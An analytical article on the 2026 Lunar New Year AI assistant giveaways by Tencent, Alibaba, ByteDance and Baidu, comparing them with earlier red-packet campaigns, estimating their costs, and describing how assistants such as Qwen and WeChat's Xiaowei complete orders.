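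The prize money was also split among more people. Alipay's New Year game asks people to collect five "fortune" cards, and everyone who completes the set shares a prize. Winners received 271.66 yuan on average in 2016, according to the article on Tongji University's website, but less than 1.2 yuan in 2017 because so many more people had completed the set. The game still drew 450 million people in 2019, but it had become a holiday game for people who already had Alipay.

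Short-video apps came next, with Kuaishou offering about a billion yuan in red packets at the 2020 Gala, while Taobao gave a similar sum in promotions and promised to buy everything in the shopping carts of 50,000 users. In 2021 Douyin became the Gala's partner and announced 2 billion yuan in gifts for the holiday. Kuaishou responded with 2.1 billion and Baidu with 2.2 billion, although neither was the Gala's partner. JD.com was the partner in 2022.

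These companies had reasons beyond imitation to sponsor the Gala. It reaches people in smaller cities and poorer provinces, many of whom were buying their first smartphone at the time, and online advertising often missed them. Most of the later sponsors already had a popular product and wanted more people to use it. But Baidu's 2019 campaign was closer to what Tencent and Alibaba attempted in 2026, because Baidu was trying to catch up with rivals that people already used every day.

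### Baidu in 2019

Baidu became the Gala's red packet partner to attract people to its main app, South China Morning Post's *Baidu seeks to play catch up in mobile app race* reported. Its eight-day campaign ended on New Year's Eve, 4 February, when it gave away 900 million yuan and 100,000 smart speakers. Chen puts the campaign's total at 1 billion yuan in red packets, while Campaign Asia's *How Baidu went all out for its Spring Gala red-packet sponsorship* (2019) puts it at 1.9 billion.

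Baidu's giveaway was very successful by the usual measures. Baidu counted 20.8 billion interactions, and its daily users rose from 160 million to 300 million. Seven of the ten most downloaded free apps in China over the holiday were Baidu's, because people could earn extra chances to win by installing them.

The surge didn't last. Baidu reported that its main app had 174 million daily users in March 2019, about 14 million more than before the campaign. Even if the red packets had brought in all 14 million, only a tenth of the extra 140 million would have stayed as daily users, and some of that growth would surely have happened anyway. The comparison is rough because Chen counts the 300 million across more than twenty Baidu apps, and because it leaves out people who came back once a week. Chen had expected many people to delete the apps after the holiday, but didn't measure retention.

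The game itself was part of the trouble. People had to collect ten cards, and only 8.1 million of the 300 million managed it, according to figures from the magazine *China Entrepreneur* that Chen cites. Alipay's game needed only five cards, and 280 million people completed the set that year.

Baidu also had no widely used payment service. To get their money out, people had to give Baidu their card details, just as WeChat users had given theirs to Tencent in 2014. Those WeChat users got a useful way to pay in return, but by 2019 most people collecting money from Baidu already had WeChat Pay or Alipay or both, so giving their card details to another company was just a nuisance.

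Players needed their friends' help to find the cards, but Baidu also had no social network, so they shared its links on WeChat. WeChat blocked the links on the first day for breaking its rules on paying people to share. Baidu switched to a text code that people had to copy from WeChat and paste into its app. Few people will do that more than once or twice to win a few yuan. Tencent's own Yuanbao had to fall back on a similar code in 2026.

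WeChat Pay became more useful as shops and taxis began to accept it, but people who searched once a week before the Gala had no reason to search every day afterward. Baidu's experience therefore doesn't prove that giveaways fail.

### Comparing payment with AI assistants

Before the 2026 holiday, Tencent's Pony Ma said he hoped the Yuanbao campaign would recreate WeChat's red packet moment at the Gala 11 years earlier, Zheng reports in *ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Target Lunar New Year TV Galas*. Tencent could again draw on WeChat's enormous audience, but this time ByteDance had partnered with the Gala.

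Tencent also left out the most important part of the original design. In 2014 people had to set up WeChat Pay, the product Tencent was promoting, to withdraw their winnings. In 2026 they could move their winnings from Yuanbao straight into their WeChat wallets, as Inside Retail describes. Most people had set up those wallets years before, so they didn't need Yuanbao once they had the cash.

Alibaba's vouchers weren't cash, but they were closer to the 2014 red packet because people who used them practised what Alibaba wanted them to do. However, linking a card in 2014 let people do something new with their phones, while ordering tea through Qwen taught them another way to buy it.

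Friends mattered a lot to WeChat's red packets. Someone without a linked bank card couldn't send one back, which was awkward when the whole family was playing. *Online Red Packets* (2017) used propensity score matching to compare similar groups that did and didn't receive red packets. It found that red packets increased participation in the group and strengthened ties between its members. The method can't rule out every hidden difference between the groups, such as a wedding that got one of them talking more.

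An AI assistant doesn't become much more useful to someone when their relatives use it too. Tencent tried to change this by letting Yuanbao join group chats, and Alibaba gave people vouchers for inviting friends. The group chats are the more promising idea because they might still be useful after the holiday, while people who send invitations to get vouchers will probably stop when the vouchers end. An assistant could also benefit from more shops, as WeChat Pay did, but Qwen started with the shops Alibaba already had.

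Assistants resemble payment apps more closely in how often people need them. Most people pay for something every day, and many could ask an assistant a question just as often. Doubao had built a large audience through such questions before the holiday. But ordering is a different habit, and someone who asks Doubao about their homework every evening may still open a delivery app when they're hungry.

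It was also easy to use both payment services. People kept Alipay and WeChat Pay on the same phone, and shops displayed codes for both. Tencent's main protection was that only WeChat could open a WeChat red packet. When Alipay let people share its own red packets on WeChat in early 2015, WeChat blocked the links in less than 12 hours. The economist Zhao Kefeng told CCTV News' *On-line Lucky Money Battle* (2015) that WeChat also blocked Alibaba's music apps, and that Taobao blocked links from WeChat in return. Despite these barriers, neither payment service drove out the other. AI assistants have fewer such barriers, so a single winner looks less likely than it did in payments.

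The two contests differ most in how costs changed as usage grew. Tencent had to pay banks fees when users sent each other money from their cards. In January 2016 alone, these fees exceeded 300 million yuan after subtracting what users had paid, according to Tencent's *Annual Report 2015*. Two months at that rate would have cost more than the entire 2015 Gala giveaway.

Tencent had called the fees a "worthwhile investment", but from March 2016 it charged people who withdrew more than a certain amount to their bank accounts. It also stopped charging for transfers between users. This gave people a reason to leave their money in WeChat, where they could spend it in shops that paid Tencent a fee. The owner of an AI assistant can't discourage use that costs it money so easily, because if it starts charging for answers, people can ask a free rival.

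## How the four giveaways worked

Tencent built its giveaway around its existing group chats, Alibaba around its existing shops and Baidu around its existing search app. ByteDance used the country's most-watched television show. People therefore learned rather different things from the rewards, and they could collect some of the rewards while hardly using AI.

### Tencent's draws and group chats

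From 1 February, people could collect a basic red packet just by opening Yuanbao. They could also enter a lucky draw to win up to about 10,000 yuan. They earned extra draws by completing AI tasks. They also got one for every friend who accepted an invitation, as Huang explains in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* (2026).

In Pekingnology's examples of the tasks, people could ask Yuanbao to check a health rumor forwarded by an older relative, estimate the calories in a New Year dinner, or arrange a film night for friends in different places. These were sensible choices because such tasks come up again after the holiday, and people who had tried Yuanbao for them might use it again.

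Inviting friends was probably an easier way to get draws, though. By 18 February Tencent had counted 3.6 billion draws and just over 1 billion tasks. If each task earned one draw, people got roughly 70 per cent of their draws some other way. Even if Tencent paid out its whole 1 billion yuan through the draws, the average draw won only 0.28 yuan. Most people were presumably playing for the slim chance of a big packet, or because their families were playing too.

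Tencent also promoted Yuanbao Pai ("party"), a group chat that Yuanbao joins as a member. People in the group can tag the assistant and ask it to settle an argument or plan a trip. Tencent was betting that people would take to AI more easily among friends than alone with a work tool. The idea suits Tencent better than its rivals because it runs WeChat, the app where most Chinese families talk. But those families already had a WeChat group and little reason to start another just to include an assistant. Tencent's developers were also still changing the product as people arrived, adding 159 features in 21 days.

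On the second day of the campaign, the commentator Ma Jinnan warned in *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent’s Great AI Expectations* (2026) that the money might attract only people who would take a red packet and leave. It was early to judge the campaign, but the basic packet did encourage that behavior.

### WeChat blocks its sister product

According to Huang, people seeking extra draws posted Yuanbao links in family groups and even homeowners' groups, and some members left or were removed over it. On 4 February, the first day people could withdraw their winnings, WeChat blocked the links. Anyone who tapped one saw a notice that the page contained content meant to induce sharing, but they could still open the page by copying the link into a browser.

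WeChat was enforcing a rule it had tightened in October 2019. Emma Lee (2019) reported that WeChat was banning posts that made people ask their contacts to click or repost in return for a discount. Tingyi Chen's *New WeChat regulation on incentivized sharing and external links* translates the rules in full. Companies may not reward users for sharing a link, tell them that sharing will improve their chances of winning something, or advertise a prize that people have to leave WeChat to collect. Yuanbao gave users an extra draw for each friend and made them open another app to get their money, so it seems to have broken the rules on both sharing and outside prizes.

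Tencent had at first defended the campaign. On 2 February the news site The Paper reported on an internal letter in which Tencent argued that the campaign was different from the marketing WeChat usually blocks, because people could claim the basic red packet without completing any tasks. That was true of the basic packet, but the argument didn't cover the extra draws, which filled the groups with links. Two days later WeChat took action, saying that users had complained of harassment.

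Yuanbao then switched to pass-phrases. The sender posted a line of text in WeChat, and the friend copied it and opened Yuanbao to claim the packet. The phrase contained no link for WeChat to block. The 2019 rules ban codes that outside software generates to identify WeChat users, but only when the codes are part of a link. The rules also forbid attempts to get around them, so WeChat would probably have had grounds to act against the phrases too.

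Copying a phrase is more trouble than tapping a link, and Huang called the block a heavy blow to the campaign. Pekingnology thought the problem soon passed. Yuanbao's daily use kept climbing until New Year's Eve, which supports Pekingnology's view.

On 6 February, the day Alibaba released its first vouchers, Qwen users said they couldn't share its campaign code on WeChat either. By then WeChat had also blocked similar links to Baidu's campaign, according to Chen Yangyuan's *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (2026). WeChat said it blocked all of them because cash offers encourage people to share links so often that they annoy other users.

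WeChat plausibly meant what it said. It acted against Yuanbao before Qwen's giveaway began, and in February 2018 it had barred several companies, including a Tencent sports site, from using red packets to get people to share links over the holiday, as Dou reported in *WeChat Bans Share-to-Moments by Other Platforms Over Spring Festival* (2018). Users also seemed to like the 2019 rules. In a post on the social network Weibo, quoted by Lee, one user complained about contacts who got in touch after "a hundred years" to ask for a click.

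Rivals have less reason to trust WeChat. It had long blocked links to Alibaba's Taobao, and Lee notes that competitors often accused it of monopolistic behavior. The timing in 2026 also helped Tencent, because WeChat let Yuanbao's links work for three days but blocked Qwen's on the day the vouchers came out. Still, the block can't have hurt Alibaba much that day, because Qwen had more orders than it could handle.

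### Alibaba's vouchers

Anyone who updated the Qwen app got a voucher worth 25 yuan, enough for a milk tea. They could spend it at more than 300,000 drinks shops, including Heytea and Luckin branches, but only by ordering through Qwen's chat box. Of the four campaigns, this one tied the reward most closely to the habit of ordering through a chatbot.

For each successful invitation, the sender received another voucher and the friend received one. A user could collect at most 21 vouchers, worth 525 yuan in total. Anyone who brought in three friends in one day also entered a draw with prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. From 13 February Alibaba too gave away cash, in red packets of up to 2,888 yuan, but vouchers remained the main part of the campaign.

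A 25-yuan voucher often pays for the whole drink, so using one is weak evidence that people would order this way by choice. The second round was a slightly better test because people could put those vouchers toward cinema tickets, flights and hotels. On an 800-yuan flight, 25 yuan is a discount of about 3 per cent, so anyone who booked one through Qwen paid nearly the full fare and must have been reasonably willing to let an assistant handle the booking.

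Alibaba extended the deadline for using the vouchers from 23 February to 28 February and then to 3 March. The extensions gave people more time to form a habit, but they also meant it took longer to tell whether people had formed one.

Alibaba also advertised on television. Qwen was the only sponsor of the Spring Festival galas in Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan, and the producers wrote it into the shows. Qwen ordered a takeaway in one sketch, assisted a magician and took part in crosstalk, a traditional form of comic dialogue. Pekingnology interpreted these appearances as a message that Qwen belongs in everyday errands. The takeaway sketch, at least, showed viewers the same use of Qwen that Alibaba was encouraging with its vouchers.

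### Ten million orders in nine hours

Alibaba released the vouchers on Friday 6 February, two days after Jack Ma visited the Qwen team. By Alibaba's count, people ordered 1 million drinks within three hours, 5 million within five hours and 10 million within nine.

| Hours after launch | Orders in that period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 million | 0.3 million |
| 3 to 5 | 4 million | 2 million |
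| 5 to 9 | 5 million | 1.25 million |

At its busiest, Qwen averaged more than 550 orders a second and couldn't keep up. The campaign page wouldn't load for users in several parts of China. Alibaba briefly stopped issuing vouchers and told Yicai, a business news service, that it was "urgently adding resources". Orders slowed after the fifth hour, perhaps because of the app's problems or because many of the keenest users had already claimed their tea.

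The shops struggled too. Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) shows delivery drivers queuing outside a milk-tea shop in Zhengzhou. Ten million drinks in nine hours, spread evenly over 300,000 shops, would be only about 33 per shop, which most could manage. Orders were presumably concentrated at the well-known chains. An assistant might have sent some customers to quieter shops, but only if they were willing to let it choose.

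Alibaba responded by extending the offer to 17 February. Qwen reached the top of Apple's free-app chart in China on the first day and was still there on 10 February. But the chart measures downloads, so it includes people who gave up on the app after the error messages.

### ByteDance on New Year's Eve

ByteDance waited until 10 February to announce its campaign. It offered cash and more than 100,000 prizes, including robots and cars, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026). The cash draws ran from 13 to 16 February, with a top red packet of 8,888 yuan (eight is a lucky number in China).

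The main event was the Spring Festival Gala on the 16th. ByteDance's cloud-computing business, Volcano Engine, was the official partner, but viewers mostly saw Doubao. It appeared in slogans and sketches, translated song lyrics as the singers performed, and supplied background on the acts. ByteDance's video model, Seedance 2.0, made some of the images on stage. A host then invited viewers to open Doubao, turn a photo into a festive avatar, make a short greeting video and enter the draws.

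Viewers responded at once. Caixin's *ByteDance's Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) reported that after one invitation, Doubao's model processed 63.3 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in a single minute. By the end of the night, ByteDance had counted more than 50 million avatars and 100 million greetings. The rush must have been easier to handle than Alibaba's, because making an avatar doesn't require a tea shop or a courier.

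ByteDance wanted people to get used to asking an AI for something they could send to a friend. CNNIC's December survey found that many already did this, so ByteDance was encouraging an existing habit among a much larger audience, while Alibaba was trying to start a new one. ByteDance's task was easier, but the habit was further from what the companies meant by a gateway, because a person who makes a dancing-horse greeting with Doubao hasn't let it choose a shop or spend any money.

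The Gala also spared ByteDance the trouble Tencent and Alibaba had with links. Viewers heard about Doubao on television, so the campaign didn't depend on WeChat to spread. People could also share Doubao's greetings in family chats without breaking the rule on rewards for sharing, because a greeting is an ordinary picture or video with no offer attached.

### Baidu's tasks in the search app

Baidu paid people to try Ernie's features, such as searching with a photo or making a video, inside the search app they already used. It offered 500 million yuan in cash between 26 January and 12 March, or about 11 million yuan a day, compared with nearly 60 million for Tencent. The smaller daily amount may be one reason so few people noticed the giveaway. Baidu was also the main AI partner of Beijing Satellite TV's gala.

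The plan was modest but in one respect sensible. Baidu had learned in 2019 that it could pay people to install apps they didn't want. In 2026 it instead paid existing users to press a button in an app they already had. Baidu told Caixin that during the campaign people generated images with Ernie 50 times as often as before and videos 40 times as often. Increases that large usually mean that hardly anyone used the features beforehand. And because Baidu was rewarding people for using them, the figures don't show how many would have done so without a reward.

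A fifth company, Ant Group, also paid cash to new users of its health assistant, Afu. By 17 February, Afu was at the top of Apple's free-app chart, ahead of Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen. An app could evidently lead the chart without the largest budget or a place at the Gala.

### What the campaigns cost

Some English-language reports give budgets ten times too large. Chinese speakers count large sums in *yi*, units of 100 million, and translation software sometimes turns a yi into a billion. Deep News' *AI Red Packet Battle Concludes with 80 Billion Yuan Investment* (2026) has this error in its title, and the correct total is about 8 billion yuan.

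The figure of 8 billion is an estimate by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, reported in Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026).

| Company | Announced budget | Morgan Stanley's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3 billion yuan | more than 5 billion |
| ByteDance | no total announced | more than 1.5 billion |
| Tencent | 1 billion yuan | no separate estimate |
| Baidu | 500 million yuan | no separate estimate |
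| All four | 4.5 billion yuan | more than 8 billion |

The numbers add up to 8 billion if Tencent and Baidu spent exactly what they had announced, so nearly all of the difference between the budgets and the estimate comes from what Alibaba and ByteDance spent.

For Alibaba, the bank multiplied the roughly 200 million orders placed through Qwen between 6 and 23 February by 25 yuan to get 5 billion yuan, then added an unspecified sum for brand marketing. The 5 billion figure assumes that every order used a voucher and that Alibaba paid the full 25 yuan each time, with no contribution from the shops.

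Small changes to these assumptions greatly change the estimate of Alibaba's spending. An 18-yuan tea may use up a voucher while costing Alibaba only 18 yuan. If each voucher used cost that much on average, and a quarter of orders used no voucher, Alibaba would have spent 2.7 billion yuan, less than it had announced. The shops may also have paid part of the cost, as brands probably did for WeChat's Gala giveaway in 2015. A tea chain that gained thousands of customers in an afternoon would have had reason to contribute.

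On the other hand, 3 billion yuan pays for only 120 million full vouchers, and people had placed about that many orders by 12 February. Alibaba then gave every user ten more vouchers. To stay within its announced budget, it could have spent an average of at most 15 yuan on each of the 200 million orders. That is possible, since plenty of milk tea in China costs less, but an average of 15 yuan would leave nothing for the cash prizes or the four provincial galas.

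So Alibaba probably spent more than 3 billion yuan. But 5 billion is close to the most that the vouchers could have cost by 23 February, unless people often used several on one order. The total could be well above 5 billion only if Alibaba spent heavily on advertising and prizes, or on vouchers used in the last eight days.

Alibaba's accounts don't show how much it spent on the giveaway. Its sales and marketing expenses rose to 53.4 billion yuan in the March quarter from 36.2 billion a year earlier. It attributed the increase mainly to fast delivery and to winning users for Qwen, but didn't say how much went to each. A giveaway cost of 5 billion yuan, a little under a third of the increase, is plausible, but so is 3 billion. Alibaba also deducts some subsidies from revenue instead of recording them as marketing, so the marketing figure may not include the full cost of the vouchers.

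The estimate for ByteDance rests on the prizes, which Morgan Stanley valued at about 1.5 billion yuan, an average of 15,000 yuan for each of the 100,000 prizes. Some were expensive, but others were smart speakers, and winners of the Mercedes-Benz got only the right to use the car. Several manufacturers also had an interest in the campaign, because Doubao's model provides the voice for the robots, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and for the assistants in the Mercedes and an Audi. If they supplied their products at a discount in return for the publicity, ByteDance paid less than the prizes were worth. The cash and the cost of appearing at the Gala would be extra, so the bank may still be right that ByteDance spent more than 1.5 billion yuan in all.

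Tencent may have spent more than the estimate suggests. Longport reports that Tencent's selling and marketing expenses rose by 44 per cent in the first quarter, to 11.3 billion yuan, mainly to promote AI-native apps and new games. The increase was about 3.5 billion yuan, more than three times the red packet budget. An unknown part of it went on games, and Yuanbao would have needed some advertising anyway, but the red packets were clearly only part of what Tencent spent to find users.

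### The regulator's warning

On Friday 13 February, in the middle of the campaigns, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, called in seven companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin, JD.com, the delivery company Meituan, and Alibaba's fast-delivery service, Taobao Flash Sale. SAMR published a notice the next day, which is why some accounts date the meeting to the 14th.

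Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies such as Alibaba* (2026) translates almost the whole notice. SAMR told the companies to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, and to make their promotions comply. It also told them to end "involutionary" competition. Cheng explains in *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (2026) that the word is common in China for rivalry that erodes everyone's profits without producing much that is new.

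SAMR didn't mention AI in the notice. Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026) reports that SAMR had been warning delivery companies about subsidies since May 2025, when it called in JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, and that it met them again that July. The February meeting could have been another step in that dispute. In its *China regulatory update* (2026), the law firm CMS writes only that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI red packets.

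The connection is likely because the companies invited included Tencent and Baidu, which don't run large food-delivery businesses but were both giving away cash through their assistants that week. Qwen's vouchers were part of both disputes, since Alibaba was promoting an AI assistant by paying for tea that its couriers delivered.

On the day of the meeting, SAMR also issued guidelines to help online platforms comply with antimonopoly law. Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026) reported that they cover eight risky practices, including forced exclusivity and selling below cost. Giving away tea resembles selling below cost, but antimonopoly law mostly concerns companies that already dominate a market, and Qwen was far behind Doubao. A regulator would have found it easier to object to Alibaba's power in shopping than to its position in AI.

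The warning had no visible effect on the campaigns. On the day SAMR published its notice, Alibaba gave each Qwen user ten more vouchers, which it later extended twice. ByteDance went ahead with the Gala two days after the notice. CMS's review, which runs to the end of April, includes a 3.6 billion yuan penalty on seven e-commerce platforms over food safety, but none over the AI giveaways.

The closest thing to a follow-up came in June, when the city of Beijing's regulator called in Taobao and Tmall, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and the social app Xiaohongshu over their promotions for the "618" midyear shopping festival. It told them to correct the problems it had found, as Lu reported in *Beijing Watchdog Tells Alibaba, JD.Com, Other E-Commerce Giants to Fix 618 Campaign* (2026). These included "billion-yuan subsidy" campaigns that paid out less than they advertised, according to the South China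 Morning Post. In February, by contrast, Alibaba paid out more than it had advertised, if Morgan Stanley is right about the holiday vouchers.

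## How an assistant completes an order, and who can stop it

Suppose someone leaving the office wants to pick up a coffee nearby for less than 30 yuan. An assistant has to find a café, choose a drink, place the order and arrange the payment. By late 2026 Chinese companies had three main ways to do this. Qwen orders from shops that sell through Alibaba. Xiaowei, Tencent's agent inside WeChat, orders through cafés' mini-programs. ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant can open a café's ordinary app and tap the buttons, much as the customer would.

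The customer has to agree in every case, but so do various companies.

| Assistant | What it uses | Where the customer pays | Who else can stop the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba's services | Alipay, within the Qwen chat | Alibaba, Ant or the café |
| Xiaowei | Mini-programs in WeChat | WeChat Pay | Tencent or the café |
| Doubao phone assistant | Apps on the phone | The app's usual checkout | The phone maker or the app's owner |

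### Qwen and Alibaba's own services

Completing an order is easiest for Qwen because Taobao's fast-delivery service already lists drinks shops with their menus and prices. Qwen can search those records instead of interpreting a page designed for people. It needs the customer's message and location to find coffee below 30 yuan a short walk away. The customer then picks a drink, checks the order and pays. Booking flights through Fliggy and concert tickets through Damai works in much the same way, as did the cinema booking that Xinhua described in February.

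Alipay's AI Pay handles the checkout. Shopping apps usually send customers to Alipay to check and approve the amount. AI Pay moves that step into the conversation with the assistant, so the customer can approve payment for the coffee without leaving Qwen. The assistant doesn't need a card number because Alipay already has one. Alipay first offered AI Pay in 2025 through the coffee chain Luckin's ordering assistant, so other companies' assistants can use it too.

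Ant said that AI Pay passed 100 million users during the holiday and handled more than 120 million transactions in February, according to China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026). That is little more than one payment per user, about as would be expected if people mostly used it to claim free tea, so the vouchers probably drove most of AI Pay's growth that month. The total is well below Qwen's roughly 200 million holiday orders, so Ant may have published an early count or left out orders that a voucher covered in full.

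Travel bookings are slightly better evidence that people will trust an assistant with money. Fliggy said that its AI orders rose more than eightfold from before the holiday, and ticket orders more than 24-fold. The air tickets cost over 700 yuan on average, so the vouchers covered little of the fare. But Alibaba had connected Qwen to Fliggy only in mid-January, and Fliggy didn't give the number of orders. If they started at a few thousand, they would still be a very small part of the holiday's travel after an eightfold rise.

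Most of what can go wrong is mundane. Qwen might treat 30 yuan as the price before a discount when the customer meant the final price, or choose a branch on the wrong side of a motorway. Customers can catch such mistakes if they read the order page. If they don't, Alibaba can't easily blame another company's software, because it runs both the assistant and the marketplace. But this also means that a fault at Alibaba can stop the whole process, as the crash on 6 February did.

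Alibaba was ready to take orders in February largely because it could connect Qwen to Taobao without asking a competitor. Ant is a separate company but works closely with Alibaba, its part-owner. The cafés had already agreed to sell through Taobao.

The same arrangement limits what Qwen can find. If the best coffee nearby comes from a café that sells only through Meituan or its own mini-program, Qwen can't order it. The customer may never learn it was an option, because a list of three coffees looks like the result of searching the whole neighborhood even when Qwen has searched only Taobao.

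Alibaba has tried to widen the range. In June 2026 it said it would open Qwen to other companies' agents, and KFC was among the brands testing this, according to TMTPost's *小微灰度的第130天*, an October article that the site labels as AI-generated. Once Qwen depends on KFC's agent, though, KFC can decide what to offer through Qwen and can leave if it dislikes the terms. Alibaba would then face much the same problem as Tencent, which has millions of mini-programs in WeChat but doesn't own most of the businesses behind them.

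### How WeChat lets an assistant use mini-programs

Tencent published its terms on 8 June 2026 in a guide for mini-program developers. *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the first trial partners included the retailer JD.com, Meituan, KFC China, Trip.com and the fashion marketplace Poizon. Tongcheng Travel and the ride-hailing company Didi were also in the early tests, according to *WeChat to integrate AI agent for food delivery, ride hailing apps* (China Economic Review, 2026). JD.com and Meituan compete with Alibaba, so Tencent could offer their services in WeChat without building its own.

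Tencent gave developers two ways to join, and they can use both. In automatic mode, the developer lets WeChat read the mini-program's source code when it reviews a new version. WeChat analyzes how the pages connect so that its AI can operate them. In developer mode, the developer writes separate functions for the AI to use and submits them for evaluation.

Automatic mode requires almost no work from a small café, but the café loses control over how the AI interprets its menu. Huxiu's *微信AI这一步，正在重排中国AI的入口战* (2026) argues that automatic mode will spread faster but be less reliable, and that it suits coffee better than insurance claims or medical appointments. That seems right, because a missed appointment with a specialist could delay someone's care by months, whereas the wrong syrup in a coffee is only a nuisance.

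Developer mode takes more effort. The café has to divide its service into functions such as finding a branch, finding a drink and creating an order. It also has to write instructions, which Tencent calls a SKILL, explaining what each function needs and in what order the AI should use them. Tencent Cloud has published a template for a coffee shop that covers every step from searching the menu to payment.

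Tencent gives the example of a latte with less sugar from an imaginary shop called WeStore. In the version published before a change in July, the order went like this:

1. The customer asks for the latte.
2. WeChat's servers load WeStore's instructions, and the model selects the function for creating an order.
3. The WeChat app on the phone downloads the necessary part of the mini-program, identifies the customer and runs the function. WeStore's server creates the order.
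4. WeChat displays the order on a card, and the customer taps to confirm the payment.
5. The model calls the payment function, WeStore's server supplies the payment details, and WeChat Pay opens its checkout.
6. WeStore's server checks that the payment went through, and WeChat shows the result.

The AI handles the conversation and decides which function to use, Tencent supplies the identity check and the checkout, and WeStore creates the order and makes the coffee. A better language model won't fix a wrong price on WeStore's server.

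On 3 July Tencent stopped functions called by the AI from opening the checkout directly. Developers had to put that step on a mini-program page or an interactive card, according to Tencent's changelog. The same restriction applied to choosing an address or a point on a map, making a phone call, scanning a code and sharing a message. The AI can prepare the order, but the customer sees a page or card before paying or giving an address. Tencent didn't give a reason in the changelog. The change makes accidental purchases less likely and brings people back to the mini-program, which the café probably prefers.

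Developers can also introduce errors. According to TMTPost, Tencent tells them to identify each drink and branch by a code, because the model may misread a name such as "orange C iced americano". In the text a function returns, they also have to describe the result before telling the AI what to do next, for example "the order data has been found; show the confirmation card and wait for the customer to tap". If they write only the instruction to show a card, the AI may skip the confirmation.

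A customer can also lose an unfinished order and have to start again. WeChat ends the session after the AI has been in the background for 30 minutes, and may end it sooner if the phone runs short of memory.

### What a café gains by joining

A café that doesn't join keeps its mini-program, and customers can still open it themselves. Coinlive reported that joining or staying out has no effect on existing services. But according to the guide, as quoted by TMTPost, WeChat's AI can't recommend or call a mini-program that hasn't joined. If most people kept ordering by hand, the café would lose little by staying out. If they got used to asking Xiaowei, they would have trouble finding the café.

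Joining doesn't guarantee any orders either. TMTPost reports that developer-mode services have to score at least 80 points each for service delivery, user experience and performance, and at least 60 for the range of tasks they cover. Tencent had published these thresholds but not the rules for choosing among services that pass, so a café could meet them all and still not know why Xiaowei sent a customer to a competitor.

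A new café with clear instructions might do well under these rules, because the assistant could find it before it had a following. An established chain might lose some of the advantage of its name. This depends on how Tencent ranks the cafés, and Tencent could easily favor those with strong past sales or, eventually, those that pay.

Mini-programs that depend on advertising, such as a free recipe service, have more reason to hesitate than a café that earns its money from coffee. In automatic mode, the AI may operate the pages while the customer stays in the conversation and never sees an advertisement. Developers also want to know whether they or WeChat will get credit for a sale that begins with Xiaowei, and TMTPost found no clear answer.

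Tencent may also charge fees for matching a customer's agent with a merchant's. Its president, Martin Lau, raised the possibility on the November earnings call, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the call. 卫夕指北 compares this to a commission on orders that Xiaowei sends to mini-programs such as Luckin's. For a café that pays nothing extra when customers find its mini-program themselves, a fee could turn Xiaowei from a convenience into another platform that takes a commission, as delivery platforms do.

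The cost of running the AI was another open question. In June, Cheng asked whether WeChat, the mini-programs or the merchants would pay for it. Fu Weigang, head of the SIFL Institute, told China Daily that the overall burden could become significant if Tencent offered these functions to all of WeChat's users. Fu also doubted that customers were ready to let AI make decisions for them, and said many automated functions had attracted attention mainly through low prices. Qwen's vouchers raise the same doubt, but Tencent will have to address it without giving away tea.

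In November Lau expected Xiaowei to cost less per quarter, even if all 1.4 billion WeChat users had access, than Yuanbao had cost in a quarter earlier in the year. Tencent relies mostly on its own small model, WeLM, and hopes to run some of the work on people's phones. But the forecast doesn't cover what Xiaowei would cost if all those users relied on it heavily to place orders.

### Xiaowei's long test

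Tencent began testing Xiaowei, WeChat's AI assistant, with a small group of users around 21 June 2026. *Chinese Super App WeChat Starts Testing AI Assistant* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Xiaowei could order takeout or taxis, buy cinema tickets, book hotels, track parcels and top up phones. Tencent was aiming for a full public release in the third quarter, according to *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026).

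Early testers found that Xiaowei often stopped just before finishing a task. *微信6年来最大改版*, by 卫夕指北, describes a day with the assistant, which often operated mini-programs by reading the screen. To buy a film ticket, the user had to open the mini-program for the last step. When a tester at Huxiu tried takeout, Xiaowei found the shop and filled in the order, but the customer had to confirm payment.

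This may be enough for a coffee order. Finding the branch and choosing the options take longer than the final tap, and most people want to see what they are paying for. The tap is more annoying with a phone top-up, where the amount and number are already clear.

WeChat may have held back to protect mini-program owners from becoming suppliers that users never see, according to Huxiu's *微信6年来最大改版* (2026), a summary of the same writer's test. It adds that taxi and top-up services probably wouldn't mind. If WeChat is too cautious, users may try Alipay or Doubao instead. Technical difficulty could be just as important. TMTPost, summarizing tests by other media, reported that Xiaowei handled a coffee order fairly well but did noticeably worse on tasks with more than three steps.

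Tencent had not fully released Xiaowei by the end of the third quarter. In September it was testing another feature with a limited group, which let one person's Xiaowei contact a friend's assistant, according to TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature* (2026). By 28 October users could reach Xiaowei from chats, search, articles, videos and WeChat on a computer. But Tencent was still testing the main button and hadn't said how many people had it.

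Tencent's results on 18 November still described a limited test, though wider than before. That day its public relations director, Zhang Jun, gave the first usage figure for Xiaowei, 30 million people a day, according to ifeng's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). That is about 2 per cent of WeChat's monthly accounts, and it includes people who asked a question or summarized a chat without ordering anything.

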